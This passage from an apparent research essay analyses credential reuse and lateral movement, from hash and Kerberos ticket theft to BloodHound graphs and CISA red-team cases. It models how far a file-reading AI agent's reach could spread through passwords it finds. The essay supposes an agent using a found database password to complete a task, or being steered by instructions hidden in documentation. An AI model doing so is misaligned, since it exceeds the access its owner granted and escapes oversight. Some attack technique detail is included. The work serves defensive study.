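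Microsoft's *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview* notes that the NT hash has no salt, a random value that makes the same password produce different hashes. Two accounts with the same password therefore have the same NT hash. If a firm sets up 300 laptops with one local administrator password, the administrator hash from any of them may give an intruder access to the rest.

Kerberos, the newer protocol, uses tickets. The user proves their identity to the domain's login server, which issues a ticket-granting ticket. When the user opens a shared folder, the computer presents that ticket and receives a service ticket for the server that holds the folder. The file server checks the service ticket instead of asking for a password. Each ticket comes with a temporary key that its holder must also use, but the computer keeps the two together, so an intruder can take both.

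A stolen service ticket gives access to one resource. An intruder with a ticket-granting ticket can request service tickets for everything the user is allowed to access, according to MITRE ATT&CK. The password hash of the account that Kerberos itself uses is even more valuable, because it lets an intruder forge ticket-granting tickets for any account in the domain. Administrators must change that account's password twice to shut the intruder out, because the domain also keeps the previous password.

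Restricting NTLM prevents some uses of a stolen hash, but an intruder may still be able to use the hash to obtain a valid Kerberos ticket. MITRE calls this "overpassing the hash".

Stolen cloud access tokens, like stolen session cookies, let an intruder bypass a second authentication factor, and MITRE ATT&CK warns that they may keep working after a password change. On Amazon's cloud, an intruder with a user's keys may be able to create a separate session that continues after the owner deactivates those keys.

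Short-lived credentials offer less protection against an intruder who is still on the machine. In 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud read short-lived identity tokens from the memory of a program that runs automated software builds. According to MITRE ATT&CK, it then exchanged them for npm publishing tokens.

### How one login leads to the next

An intruder might find a local administrator's password in a file on a receptionist's laptop that holds little else of value. A support technician might then connect to the laptop by remote desktop to fix a printer. According to Microsoft's *Remote Credential Guard*, unless an organisation has set up a safer mode, users must pass their credentials to the remote machine, where an attacker may steal them. If the laptop is an older one without isolated storage, the intruder can use the local administrator's rights to read the technician's password hash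 from memory.

The technician has administrator rights on every laptop in the firm and on a file server. The intruder uses the hash to log in to the file server, where a domain administrator has left a session open. The intruder then reads the domain administrator's credentials from that server's memory, which gives them control of the domain. None of the steps after reaching the laptop required exploiting a software flaw.

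An intruder searches everything their current rights let them read, tries the credentials they find, and searches again with any new access. This cycle stops when nothing they find gives them new access. According to MITRE's ATT&CK entries, intruders can use local accounts to take credentials from memory, and those credentials can give them domain accounts, which give access to more machines. A program can also run the cycle automatically, as the destructive malware NotPetya did.

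The intruder's most important step was moving from reading files to reading memory. With an ordinary account, the intruder could read only what people had left in accessible places. The local administrator's password also let the intruder read, from memory, the credentials of everyone with an open session on the laptop. A single secret in a text file can therefore expose others that nobody saved in a readable file.

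The technician's login also made the security of the firm's other machines depend on the laptop. The clean source principle in Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* prohibits this by requiring everything a system's security depends on to be as trustworthy as the system itself. For example, when a domain administrator signs in to a receptionist's laptop, the security of the whole domain depends on that laptop.

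Microsoft's LAPS tool automatically gives each machine a different local administrator password, which makes it harder to move between similar machines. The Russian group Turla has exploited networks where local accounts shared a password. But unique passwords wouldn't have stopped the intruder in the story from using the technician's account, because it was a domain account with administrator rights on every laptop. MITRE warns that this arrangement is often equivalent to using one local administrator password everywhere. LAPS also stores the passwords centrally, so the firm has to control who can look them up.

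Separate administrator tiers would have helped more. Under Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*, organisations restrict where powerful accounts can log in, so that their credentials never reach less secure machines. A domain administrator would use a separate account for the domain's central servers, and Windows would block that account from logging in to the file server. Administrators also shouldn't do this work on the computer they use for email and web browsing. Microsoft's newer guidance, *Establish a privileged access strategy*, recommends allowing privileged work only through a few closely monitored routes, using trusted devices and accounts.

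With tiers, an intruder can still move between machines in the same tier, so the technician's account could still have opened every laptop. Tiers also require extra accounts, often extra computers, and administrators who don't make exceptions during an outage. A backup or monitoring account that works in every tier can undo much of the separation, and so can running a file-reading agent on the computer reserved for managing the domain. The agent then has the administrator's access to files, and the domain's security depends partly on what the agent does with them.

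## A graph model of credential reuse and what it predicts for AI agents

An intruder who reads credentials, logs in with them and reads again is following a path through the network. A defender who knows which accounts can log in where, and whose credentials are on which machines, can calculate in advance how far an intruder could get from any starting point. Researchers at Microsoft did this for a very large organisation in 2009. With a few changes, the same calculation can be used to make predictions about AI agents that read files.

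### The identity snowball

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) introduced the term "identity snowball" for an attack that starts from one compromised machine. The attacker uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over other machines they administer, then repeats the process with the identities of anyone else logged in on those machines.

The researchers mapped one organisation, which they didn't name, over eight and a half days in March 2007. It had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are sets of accounts that share permissions. An arrow from one item to another meant that whoever controlled the first could also control the second. Each machine had arrows to the accounts that logged in to it. Each account had arrows to its groups, and accounts and groups had arrows to the machines they administered. The map had about 4.5 million arrows,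 and an attacker could spread along any chain of them.

They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those someone had logged in to during the period. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines. The researchers kept the exact numbers above 1,000 confidential.

Their tool, Heat-ray, looked for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the map into large pieces. An administrator accepted or rejected each proposed change, and the program learned from the answers which changes would get in the way of people's work. After one round, 453 of 1,000 sampled machines could still lead to more than 1,000 others. After ten rounds, 41 could. Choosing the changes took less than three hours, and the administrator accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals. The improvement was calculated from the map, and nobody tested it by attacking the real network.

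Simpler rules worked less well. Removing administrator rights from the 167 groups that looked most dangerous left 503 of 1,000 machines as starting points for a large attack. Letting each account log in on only one machine left 776. Applying both rules left 240. Much of the danger came from how permissions combined across the network, which nobody could see by looking at one group or account at a time.

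The researchers' map assumed that every login might happen again, which exaggerates what an attacker could do at any given moment. They therefore also tested the assumptions most favourable to the defender, that no login recurs and that the ticket it leaves on the machine disappears at once. The attacker still reached more than 700 other machines within a day from the median starting machine.

The results came from a single organisation, and in 2009 the researchers knew of no such attack inside a large company's network. They expected similar results elsewhere, reasoning that administrators everywhere grant extra rights to get a job done and have no tool that shows the combined effect.

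### BloodHound

Heat-ray relied on data-collection systems that had taken several person-years to build. BloodHound, an open-source program released in 2016, made similar maps available to any tester with access to a Windows domain. In *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, a talk by the program's creators, Robbins says that until then testers gathered credentials, checked what they gave access to and repeated the process, seeing the whole path only at the end. In the talk's example, Bob administers Steve's computer and Steve administers Mary's, so Bob is in effect an administrator of Mary's computer, perhaps without anyone having intended it.

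*State of Attack Path Management* (2025), by SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, distinguishes an access graph from an attack graph. An access graph lists what each identity may use. An attack graph also reflects that someone who controls a machine may be able to take over the identity of anyone logged in to it. Auditors usually check the access graph, so a network can pass every review and still contain a short route from an ordinary account to control of the domain.

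SpecterOps reports more than 20,000 downloads a month for *BloodHound Community Edition*. In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo (2026) describes this kind of analysis as standard industry practice, but cites a 2025 finding that about 70 per cent of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to the most privileged accounts and systems.

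The early maps covered permissions and logins but not passwords that people had left in files. *Taming the Attack Graph* (Crandell, 2025) describes a test that showed the need to include such passwords too. The testers had obtained an administrator's token for a company's GitHub account, which let them open a list of warnings about secrets that developers had saved in their code by mistake. The list included the secrets themselves. Some still worked, and the testers tried one after another until they found one with the Google cloud access they needed.

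A colleague of Crandell's called the list a "credential watering hole", meaning one place that holds credentials for many systems. Crandell also counts file shares, wikis and ticketing systems as watering holes, and released an extension that adds found secrets to BloodHound's maps. An AI agent that answers questions about a company's documents reads much of its material from such places. Some developers now also give agents the map. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a penetration-testing agent that uses a stored graph of identities and credentials to plan its next steps.

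### The model

If everything except reading and logging in is left out, one line describes the cycle:

A(k+1) = A(k) ∪ C(M(A(k)))

A(0) is the set of identities at the start, such as the account an agent runs under. M(A) is the set of systems that the identities in A can read. C(M(A)) is the set of identities whose credentials the identities in A can read on those systems. The symbol ∪ joins two sets, so each step keeps the old identities and adds any new ones. The calculation stops when a step adds nothing.

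The process always stops, because a network has a limited number of identities and the set of collected identities never shrinks. The order in which someone searches the machines affects how long this takes but not which identities are in the final set. The real privilege of the starting account is whatever that final set permits, which can include changing and deleting data, even though the agent only read files and logged in.

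*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that in a well-designed system, authority can only shrink as one party passes it to another. If a manager gives an assistant some of her powers, the assistant can pass on no more than those. Credentials that an agent finds, by contrast, add to the access it already has. An owner who reviews the permissions they gave an agent is therefore checking A(0), which may be much smaller than the set the agent ends up with.

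### A theatre with five machines

Suppose a small theatre has five machines, and an employee starts an agent on a laptop. The agent begins with the employee's account.

| Machine | Account that can read it | Credentials readable there |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Employee | Test |
| File server | Employee | Test (another copy) |
| Test server | Test | Website |
| Web server | Website | Bookings |
| Bookings server | Bookings | None |

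The steps are:

A(0) = {Employee}

A(1) = {Employee, Test}

A(2) = {Employee, Test, Website}

A(3) = {Employee, Test, Website, Bookings}

A(4) = A(3)

The employee's account can read the laptop and the file server, and both contain the password for the test account. That password opens the test server, where a script contains the key for updating the website. The web server stores the bookings password, which it needs to show which seats are free. The bookings server holds no new credentials, so the process stops.

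The agent could read two machines at the start. It can now read all five and change the website and customers' bookings, even though nobody has altered the employee's file permissions.

Suppose the theatre replaces the website key and keeps the new one off the test server. A(1) is unchanged, but the test server gives the agent no new access, so A(2) = A(1). The agent can read three machines and can't change the website or the bookings. The bookings password is still in a readable file on the web server, but the agent can't reach that server.

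Deleting the test password from the laptop would have changed nothing, because the file server has another copy. Replacing the key in the test server's script cuts off the two machines that matter most, though few people would put that script at the top of a list of sensitive files.

### When the spread dies out

In a larger network, the spread depends on how much each new machine adds. Call a credential useful if it still works and opens one machine the intruder hasn't already reached, and let R be the average number of useful credentials on each newly reached machine. The first machine then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is less than one, the expected total is:

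1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is two machines when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9, and the spread dies out whenever R is below one. When R is 2, the number of new machines doubles at each step, and the tenth step alone adds 1,024 if the network is large enough. For any R above one, the spread tends to grow until the intruder runs out of new machines, though it can still fail early if the first few hold nothing useful.

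Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014), in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, used a theorem that makes this precise for a simple random network. There are n computers, and each stores the credentials of d accounts, chosen at random from m accounts. An account's credentials also open every computer that stores them. The threshold is where:

d(d − 1)n / m = 1

The left-hand side is roughly the average number of further computers an intruder can reach from each computer. An intruder who arrives with one credential finds d − 1 others, and each opens about dn/m computers. Below the threshold, even the largest group of connected computers is almost certainly tiny compared with the network, while above it, one group contains a substantial share of the computers. With 1,000 computers and 10,000 accounts, the left-hand side is 0.6 if each computer stores three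 credentials and 2 if it stores five.

The researchers then tried this on a working day's logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, involving 9,857 computers and 8,272 users. In a simulation, they limited both the number of users' credentials each computer could store and the number of computers that could store each user's credentials. The largest connected group had 26 computers with a limit of three and 1,476 with a limit of five.

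When they limited only the computers, the largest group grew quickly as they raised the limit, but there was no longer a threshold at which it suddenly jumped. This was because a few accounts that logged in to many computers connected groups that would otherwise have been separate. A low average can therefore make a network look safer than it is if one backup account logs in everywhere.

A high average can also mislead. Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, modelled credential theft as an infection spreading through a real Windows network. Through local administrator credentials alone, each machine gave direct access to an average of 2.6 others. Following every chain to its end raised the average only to 2.9, because many machines led to the same few others, which gave access to little else. R therefore has to count only the new machines an intruder reaches along a route,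 rather than every connection in the network.

Powell then added the credentials that other administrators leave on machines they log in to. The number of connections rose from 8,747 to 547,334, and an intruder could now reach an average of 373 other machines from each one, out of about 3,600. An intruder who could also take these credentials could move widely through a network where the first kind alone allowed almost no movement.

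### Simplifications

The formula assumes that the intruder finds every readable credential, tries it everywhere it might work and is never caught. In practice, an intruder may overlook a file or not know which server a password belongs to. A failed login can also lock an account or alert someone who then shuts the intruder out. The set of identities would then shrink, which the formula doesn't allow.

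It also leaves out time. A password that worked on Monday may have changed by Friday, and an administrator's ticket may stay on a machine for only an hour. Firewalls can block a login even when the password is right, so M must include only systems that the intruder can connect to.

The formula adds an identity whenever its credential is readable, so a password that needs a second factor should count only if that factor is also available. Otherwise, the final set of identities will be too large.

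The formula also ignores software flaws, guessed passwords and people who can be tricked into helping. If the map is complete, the final set is an upper limit on what someone can reach by reusing readable credentials, but a determined attacker could reach more by other means.

### Six predictions for a file-reading agent

Applied to an agent that can read files, run programs and connect to other machines, the model gives six predictions.

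1. An agent's reach will exceed its file permissions. A coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user, including to login credentials it could use, as *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out. The model adds that those credentials may open systems the user has never used. This would be wrong for a particular agent if the files it can read contained no working credentials, or only ones for systems it could already reach.

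2. Leftover credentials will matter more than software flaws. No step in the cycle needs a flaw, so installing every security update leaves the final set unchanged. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) likewise finds that credentials lying within an agent's reach create risks even when all its tools work correctly. Agents add to the supply. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in settings files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 2,117 of them were valid, so most leftovers open nothing, but a searcher needs only one that does.

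3. Cheap and thorough reading will raise the yield. Suppose each machine holds two useful credentials on average, and a hurried person finds 40 per cent of them. R is then 0.8, and the expected total is five machines. An agent that reads every file and finds 80 per cent has an R of 1.6, which is above the threshold. The percentages are invented, but they show that a moderate improvement in searching can turn a spread that dies out into one that grows. The effect should be largest where secrets are scattered through notes and old scripts, and smallest where they lie in standard locations that a simple program can check.

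4. The steps will go faster. Even human attackers can move quickly once they have a list of targets. In 2004, somebody broke into universities, companies and laboratories through SSH. At one site, the logs showed connections to other servers starting immediately after the attacker read a user's list of known servers, according to Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2006), in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*. Powell cites an estimate that intruders take two hours on average to make their first move to another machine. An agent can shorten the part of that time spent reading and deciding. It can't make an administrator log in sooner, so a route that depends on fresh credentials in memory will still involve waiting.

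5. The logins will look legitimate. The server receives the right credential, often from a machine the account's owner really uses. The failed attempts are easier to notice. Schechter and colleagues point out that when only 20 per cent of a program's connection attempts succeed, the rate is already low enough to suggest an attack. An agent that tries every old password it finds will give itself away more readily than one that first works out where each password belongs.

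6. Scoping, expiry and second factors will still stop the spread. In the formula, narrow permissions shrink M, while expiry and second factors shrink C. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends giving agents credentials that have limited scope, expire and can't be passed on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes keeping credentials with an intermediary that carries out approved requests, so that the agent never sees them. A more capable agent gains little against these measures, because no amount of careful reading makes an expired key work. Stolen tickets remain a gap.

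### Objections

An agent that finds the password to a database in the same building can log in if it has a connection to the database, even if it has no way to send the password to anyone else. Preventing the agent from sending secrets out therefore addresses theft by an outsider, but not the agent's own use of them.

Many agents have such a connection. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Many systems run skills directly on the user's computer, where they can access both credential files and the network. Blocking the obvious ways out may not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which a tool intended for testing gave outsiders access to an agent's files. The objection does hold for an agent with no network connection, because M in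 the formula then contains only the machine the agent is on, and the spread can't leave it.

A stronger objection is that the most alarming figures come from credentials in memory, which an ordinary agent can't read. The snowball attack in Heat-ray needed people to be logged in to machines that the attacker fully controlled. Even the smaller of Powell's two networks assumed administrator rights on each machine. Neither result shows how far an agent could get by opening files from an ordinary account, so it would be wrong to conclude that 98 per cent of agents could reach 1,000 machines.

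The evidence on files alone is older and thinner. Schechter and colleagues collected data from 173 machines and found 447 private keys, of which 276 (62 per cent) had no passphrase. Starting from a typical machine and following users' lists of known servers led to the addresses of about 2,000 other machines in three steps, but the researchers didn't test whether the keys would give access to those machines. SSH's developers have since adopted a way to obscure the lists.

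Agents have some advantages that the objection overlooks. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined how coding agents store their own credentials and found them in environment variables and settings files, which any program running under the same account can read. An administrator's password in one of the files could also give the agent access to memory, as it did for the intruder on the receptionist's laptop. How far access could spread from files alone remains an open question, and it probably varies a great deal between networks.

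An agent's task can give it a reason to use a password it finds. This answers the last objection, that an agent has no motive because, unlike a thief, it doesn't want what the password opens. If an agent is asked to fix a test, and the test fails because the agent can't log in to a database, a password in the next folder looks like a way to finish the job. Someone else can also give the agent a reason by hiding instructions in a project's documentation, as *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes.

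These replies show how an agent might come to use a credential, but not how often it would. The model predicts what is possible, not what an agent will choose, because its formula has no term for intention. It assumes that whoever finds a credential will try it, which is reasonable for an intruder but may be quite wrong for an agent trained to ask first.

The gap between the two can last for years. SpecterOps has found companies where every ordinary user was mistakenly made an administrator of every workstation. Nobody noticed because the users never used those rights. When an attacker took over one of those accounts, they used the rights to take control of all the workstations within moments.

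## What penetration tests and incident statistics show

A credential graph shows where an intruder could go. Penetration testers find out which of those routes work by logging in with the credentials they find and recording what happens. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure such as water and power, publishes results from many such tests. Security firms publish counts of the real intrusions they investigate for clients.

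### CISA's yearly assessments

CISA tests federal agencies, infrastructure operators and some state and local bodies, and the US Coast Guard does the same for ports and shipping. *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (CISA, 2024) reports that they carried out 143 of these assessments that fiscal year. The testers label each successful step with an ATT&CK technique, so the results show which techniques succeeded most often.

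Valid Accounts, the use of an existing account, was the most common successful technique at several stages. It accounted for 41 per cent of successful attempts to get into a network, 42 per cent of successful attempts to keep access and 45 per cent of successful attempts to gain more privileges. In earlier years the testers mostly used it to get in. CISA concludes that an attacker "can do a lot with a small number of credentials" obtained early.

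The label covers much more than discovered credentials, though. It includes default passwords left unchanged after installation, former employees' accounts, and passwords that testers cracked from stolen hashes. The Coast Guard found default passwords at 94.4 per cent of the organisations it assessed. An intruder can usually find a default password in the manufacturer's manual, without searching anyone's files.

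The percentages are shares of the steps that worked, although CISA describes them as success rates across all the assessments. CISA's *FY21 RVA Results* gives the example that valid accounts got testers into the network in 51.5 per cent of that year's 112 assessments. But 51.5 per cent of 112 is 57.7, which is not a whole number. The percentages for getting in add up to 100 and fit a total of 136 successes, 70 of them with valid accounts. If those 70 successes came from 70 different organisations, the technique worked at about 62 per cent of the organisations assessed. If testers sometimes succeeded twice at the same organisation, it worked at fewer.

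CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), the chart that accompanies the 2023 analysis, has the same problem. It also lists 145 assessments instead of 143.

### How often testers found secrets on disk

The 2021 results come closest to isolating discovered credentials because they list the ways testers obtained a credential. CISA published only percentages, so the last column gives whole numbers that fit them, out of a total of 306.

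| How the testers obtained the credential | Share of successes | Likely number |
|---|---|---|
| Copying it from the operating system's memory or password stores | 20.6% | 63 |
| Posing as another machine on the network and receiving its login | 19.9% | 61 |
| Reading it in a file | 15.4% | 47 |
| Requesting a service ticket and guessing the password behind it | 11.1% | 34 |
| Listening to network traffic | 10.1% | 31 |
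| Reading it in the Windows registry | 2.3% | 7 |
| Taking a private key | 0.3% | 1 |
| Other ways | 20.3% | 62 |

Files, the registry and private keys together account for about 55 successes, or 18 per cent. That is close to the share for memory and password stores, so testers got nearly as many credentials from places that an ordinary account can often open as from places that normally require administrator rights. However, some testers may already have had administrator rights when they opened those files, and CISA doesn't report how many.

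Testers had 55 successes across 112 organisations, so they found a secret in one of these places at no more than half of them. The 2023 chart suggests that little had changed. Files again had their own slice, and no slice for obtaining credentials was larger than about 15 per cent.

These figures count the times a tester obtained a credential, whether or not it gave access to anything. CISA's separate figures for lateral movement show how testers got from one machine to the next, but not where the credentials came from. In 2023, pass the hash made up 27 per cent of successful moves and stolen Kerberos tickets another 17 per cent. Both techniques usually use credentials taken from a machine's memory rather than from a settings file.

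The lateral-movement figures support the prediction that leftover credentials matter more than software flaws. In 2021, only 5.7 per cent of successful moves exploited a flaw in a service on another machine, while remote desktop alone accounted for 17.5 per cent. The testers' methods exaggerate the difference, because testers look for the easiest route and avoid risking disruption to the organisation's work. Exploiting a flaw can crash a server, which logging in rarely does, so a criminal who doesn't mind crashing servers might rely on flaws more often.

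CISA warns in *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* that its samples are too small to give a rigorous statistical picture of American organisations. Most of the organisations tested had also requested the test. They may take security more seriously than most, or they may have a particular reason to worry, so it's hard to tell which way this skews the results.

### A shared drive that opened hundreds of servers

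CISA also runs longer tests, in which a red team imitates a determined attacker for about three months. Its reports on these tests describe what happened after the team found a credential, which the yearly percentages don't show.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one such test at an infrastructure organisation. After its phishing emails failed, the team got in through a web shell, a hidden page for running commands on a web server. Someone had probably left it there after an earlier security exercise. The web shell gave the team an ordinary account on the server, and lax permissions let them gain root access.

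The server was connected to a shared drive that held the home folders of hundreds of Linux users. Root on one machine doesn't normally have root's powers over such a drive, but the organisation had switched off that protection to keep a few old systems working. The team could therefore read everybody's files.

The team searched them for keys, passwords and command histories, and found 61 private keys for remote login and a file containing a working user name and password for the Windows domain. Two of the accounts it could now use had root access to hundreds of servers. Within a week of getting in, the team had moved to several Linux servers. One of these managed other machines and held another key, which gave access to six of the organisation's sensitive business systems.

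The same drive also gave the team a way into the Windows network, through a certificate file with no password. The team guessed from the file's name that it belonged to a particular Windows server, and the certificate helped them take over that server, which stored the login tickets of anyone who connected to it. They then made the domain's central server connect, took its ticket and had control of the domain about two weeks after first getting in. They never found a route to the industrial equipment, although a password in one user's home folder did open a screen for monitoring alarms.

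In terms of the graph model, a single drive supplied most of the useful credentials in the first round of reading. The organisation could have prevented much of this without fixing hundreds of servers, either by leaving the default protection on or by requiring passphrases for the keys.

A coding agent working for one of those Linux users would have seen only that user's folder. CISA also noticed what appeared to be passwords in the description fields of Windows accounts. Every user in the domain could read those fields, so an agent wouldn't have needed special rights to read them.

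Although the intrusion had been easy, the defenders contained much of it. After CISA told them about the flaw in the web server, they found much of the team's activity on Linux and, over several weeks, removed it from all but four machines. They noticed that the management server's root key was logging in to many machines at unusual times and for unusual durations, and from this they discovered that the team had reached the server.

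On Windows, where nobody was watching for this sort of odd behaviour, the defenders missed the forged tickets. On Linux they noticed the intruder, but removing it in a real attack would have required the organisation to shut down the management server, which would have stopped hundreds of systems from working.

### Found passwords that failed

*CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (CISA, 2023) describes a 2022 test at a large organisation with several sites. The red team first got in by emailing seven employees, two of whom ran the file it sent them. It then used BloodHound's data collector to map the network, found which ordinary employees had administrator rights on a SharePoint server, and sent those employees a second round of emails, which deceived one of them.

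The team took the credentials of everyone logged in to that server from its memory, and soon controlled the domain. It had not yet used any password found in a file. Files became important later, when the team tried to reach two especially sensitive systems that it couldn't access directly even with control of the domain.

On the server that managed the organisation's devices, the team found credentials in plain text in some scripts. The team could not use them on the software maker's login page, which redirected to the organisation's single sign-on. But the team could already edit the device-management database, so it gave one of the accounts in the scripts administrator rights there. It then used the management system to take over employees' workstations.

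On one of those workstations, the shell history contained remote-login passwords that the user had apparently typed at the wrong prompt. The team tried them on one of the sensitive systems but couldn't get in, and never learned why. On another workstation, it found a text file of the user's passwords, which followed a pattern that let the team work out the password for the user's workstation account. That user's command history also contained possible passwords, along with commands for connecting to other machines. The team tried to log in to the same sensitive system from that workstation, but a request for a second factor stopped the attempt.

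A count of credentials obtained would include all of these as successes, but none of them got the team into either target. The second factor worked as the model predicts. However, the team ran out of time before it could try to bypass the second factor, so the test doesn't show that it would have kept them out indefinitely.

The testers noticed how the user made up the passwords in the text file and used that to work out another password. A simple search program would only have copied out the listed passwords and tried them, but a capable language model can also make this sort of inference. The graph model's formula doesn't count passwords guessed this way.

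The organisation had what CISA calls a mature cyber posture, but it never detected the team, even when the team tried to set off a response in the final phase.

### Administrator passwords in setup scripts

Investigators sometimes find exposed credentials without knowing whether anyone has used them. CISA and the US Coast Guard (CISA and USCG, 2025) searched an infrastructure organisation's network for signs of an intruder, at its invitation. They found none, but they did find scripts that created administrator accounts on workstations, with the passwords in plain text. The passwords never expired, and each was the same on many machines.

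With the organisation's permission, the investigators took a password from one of the scripts and logged in to the administrator account on a workstation. They then used the same account to open a remote desktop connection to a second workstation. This small test went from a password in a file to a login on another machine without exploiting a software flaw. According to CISA and USCG, the password would have worked on any workstation that had the account, but servers weren't affected.

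Of CISA's published cases, this one is probably the closest to the position of an agent on an office computer. Nobody needed to read memory or forge a ticket. An agent that an employee had asked to tidy up old scripts could have found the password, if the employee's account could open the files. The password would then have given the agent administrator rights on many machines.

The investigators also found that an ordinary account on an office workstation could connect to a system in the part of the network that controls industrial equipment. They didn't log in to that system, but a firewall should have blocked the connection.

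The finding that no intruder had been there is uncertain because CISA and USCG couldn't check whether anyone had misused the administrator accounts. The workstations didn't send their event records to the central monitoring system, and the organisation hadn't kept its logs for long enough.

All three organisations had agreed to let CISA test them, and a volunteer's defenders may be more alert than usual if they know a test is coming. CISA sometimes avoids this problem, as in early 2023, when it ran a long simulated attack on a federal agency without notice. But CISA also chooses which tests to write up, and a test in which the team found nothing makes a less instructive advisory. The cases show how far a found credential can lead, but not how often one leads that far.

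### What incident-response firms count

Investigators of real intrusions avoid some of these problems, because the intruder is a criminal or a spy and the victim didn't volunteer. Credentials seem even more important in their figures. Sophos traced 67 per cent of the 661 cases behind its 2026 figures to identity. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at more than 750 cases for its 2026 figures and found that identity drove 65 per cent of initial access.

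Both figures are about how intrusions began. "Identity" is also a broad category that can cover a password an employee typed into a fake website, a password a criminal bought or guessed, and a stolen browser session.

Unit 42's 65 per cent is based on how intruders first got in, so it doesn't estimate how often they rely on secrets they find in files. It would include an intruder who buys an employee's password, logs in and finds nothing else of use. It wouldn't count an intruder who gets in through a flaw in a firewall, finds a backup password in a script and uses it to reach every server in the company, even though that intrusion depends far more on a discovered credential.

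*Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) reports that intruders had high privileges from the start in 47 per cent of the incidents that the security firm ReliaQuest investigated in 2025. These intruders had obtained powerful credentials before they entered the network, so they didn't have to look for an administrator's password. In the other 53 per cent, intruders began with less access. Some of them presumably found better credentials inside, but ReliaQuest's figure doesn't separate them from intruders who used a software flaw or got no further.

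None of these figures separately measures credentials that an intruder found after getting in. The closest is CISA's 18 per cent from 2021, which comes from testers and measures only how they obtained credentials.

### How quickly intruders move on

ReliaQuest also measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and first lateral movement. In 2025 the average was 34 minutes and the fastest was four minutes. Feminella and Keyes report that the fastest case was 85 per cent quicker than the fastest in 2024, which implies that the 2024 case took about 27 minutes.

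An incident has a breakout time only if the intruder moved to a second machine, so the average excludes intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine and those where the intruder found no way onward. A few very slow intrusions could also raise the average well above the typical breakout time. The four-minute record is a single incident out of thousands.

An intruder who arrives with an administrator's credentials can move on at once, which is the reason Feminella and Keyes give for short breakout times. Breakout time therefore doesn't measure how long it takes to find a password. The estimate Powell cited in 2019, two hours to the first move, came from different cases, so the difference between it and 34 minutes doesn't measure a trend.

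CISA's red team took up to a week to spread to several Linux servers, even though it had found keys to hundreds of them. It was trying to stay hidden and had three months. Thieves who want to copy data and leave have less reason to be patient. ReliaQuest recorded one case in which data left the network after six minutes.

These timings matter for AI agents because they show how little time defenders have to respond. If a person with the right credentials can reach a second machine within four minutes, a company can't count on somebody reading an alert in time. It has to limit in advance what the credential gives access to, or let software block the account. An agent might well search files faster than these intruders did, but ReliaQuest's figures don't show how much of the 34 minutes the intruders spent searching.

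### Intrusions that nobody reports

Incident-response firms investigate only intrusions that someone noticed, at organisations that could pay for help. An intruder who logs in with a found password and behaves like its owner is among the least likely to be noticed. The firms' cases therefore probably underrepresent such intrusions and overrepresent those in which the intruder encrypted files and demanded money.

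The firms that publish these figures have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Feminella and Keyes recommend automated defence and then promote ReliaQuest's own product, which they say contains threats in an average of four minutes, the same as the fastest breakout time. Their timings may be accurate, but a firm that sells speed has a reason to lead with its fastest case. Companies that sell identity products likewise benefit when a broad heading such as "identity" covers two-thirds of cases.

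CISA has no product to sell, and its testers know where they found each password because they found it themselves. An investigator who arrives after a break-in has to work this out from records. Login records usually show which account the intruder used and when, but not whether the password came from a phishing email, a criminal market or a script on another machine. To tell these apart, the investigator also needs records of which files the intruder opened. Many organisations don't keep file records, and the one that CISA and the Coast Guard searched in 2025 wasn't even collecting login records from its workstations.

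## Four intrusions by people that turned on a found credential

Incident statistics rarely distinguish passwords that intruders found in files from those they bought or guessed. Accounts of single intrusions sometimes do, because investigators follow the intruder from one system to the next. Four such accounts describe intrusions at the ride-hailing company Uber, two unnamed Australian organisations and a customer of the security firm Huntress. All four intruders sought more logins once inside, but the ones they found didn't always work.

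### Uber, 2022

In September 2022 an intruder logged in to Uber's network as one of its contractors. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), malware had infected the contractor's personal device, and the intruder had probably bought the contractor's company password on a criminal market. Uber also required the contractor to approve each login, so the intruder kept trying until the contractor approved one.

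The intruder then got into several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in tools such as Slack and Google's office software. Uber's update doesn't explain how, but The Stack reported the intruder's claim to have found a shared network folder containing PowerShell scripts, small programs that administrators write to automate their work. One script contained the user name and password of an administrator of Thycotic, a system for storing the passwords of powerful accounts and controlling who may use them. The intruder said the scripts led to Uber's Amazon cloud, its Google tools and two services that handled employees' logins.

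The script probably contained a password because it had to run unattended, and even a script that fetches passwords from a central store needs a secret to log in there. An account that can fetch a single password is usually enough. The account in Uber's script apparently belonged to an administrator, so a file in a shared folder gave access to the store that held the company's other secrets.

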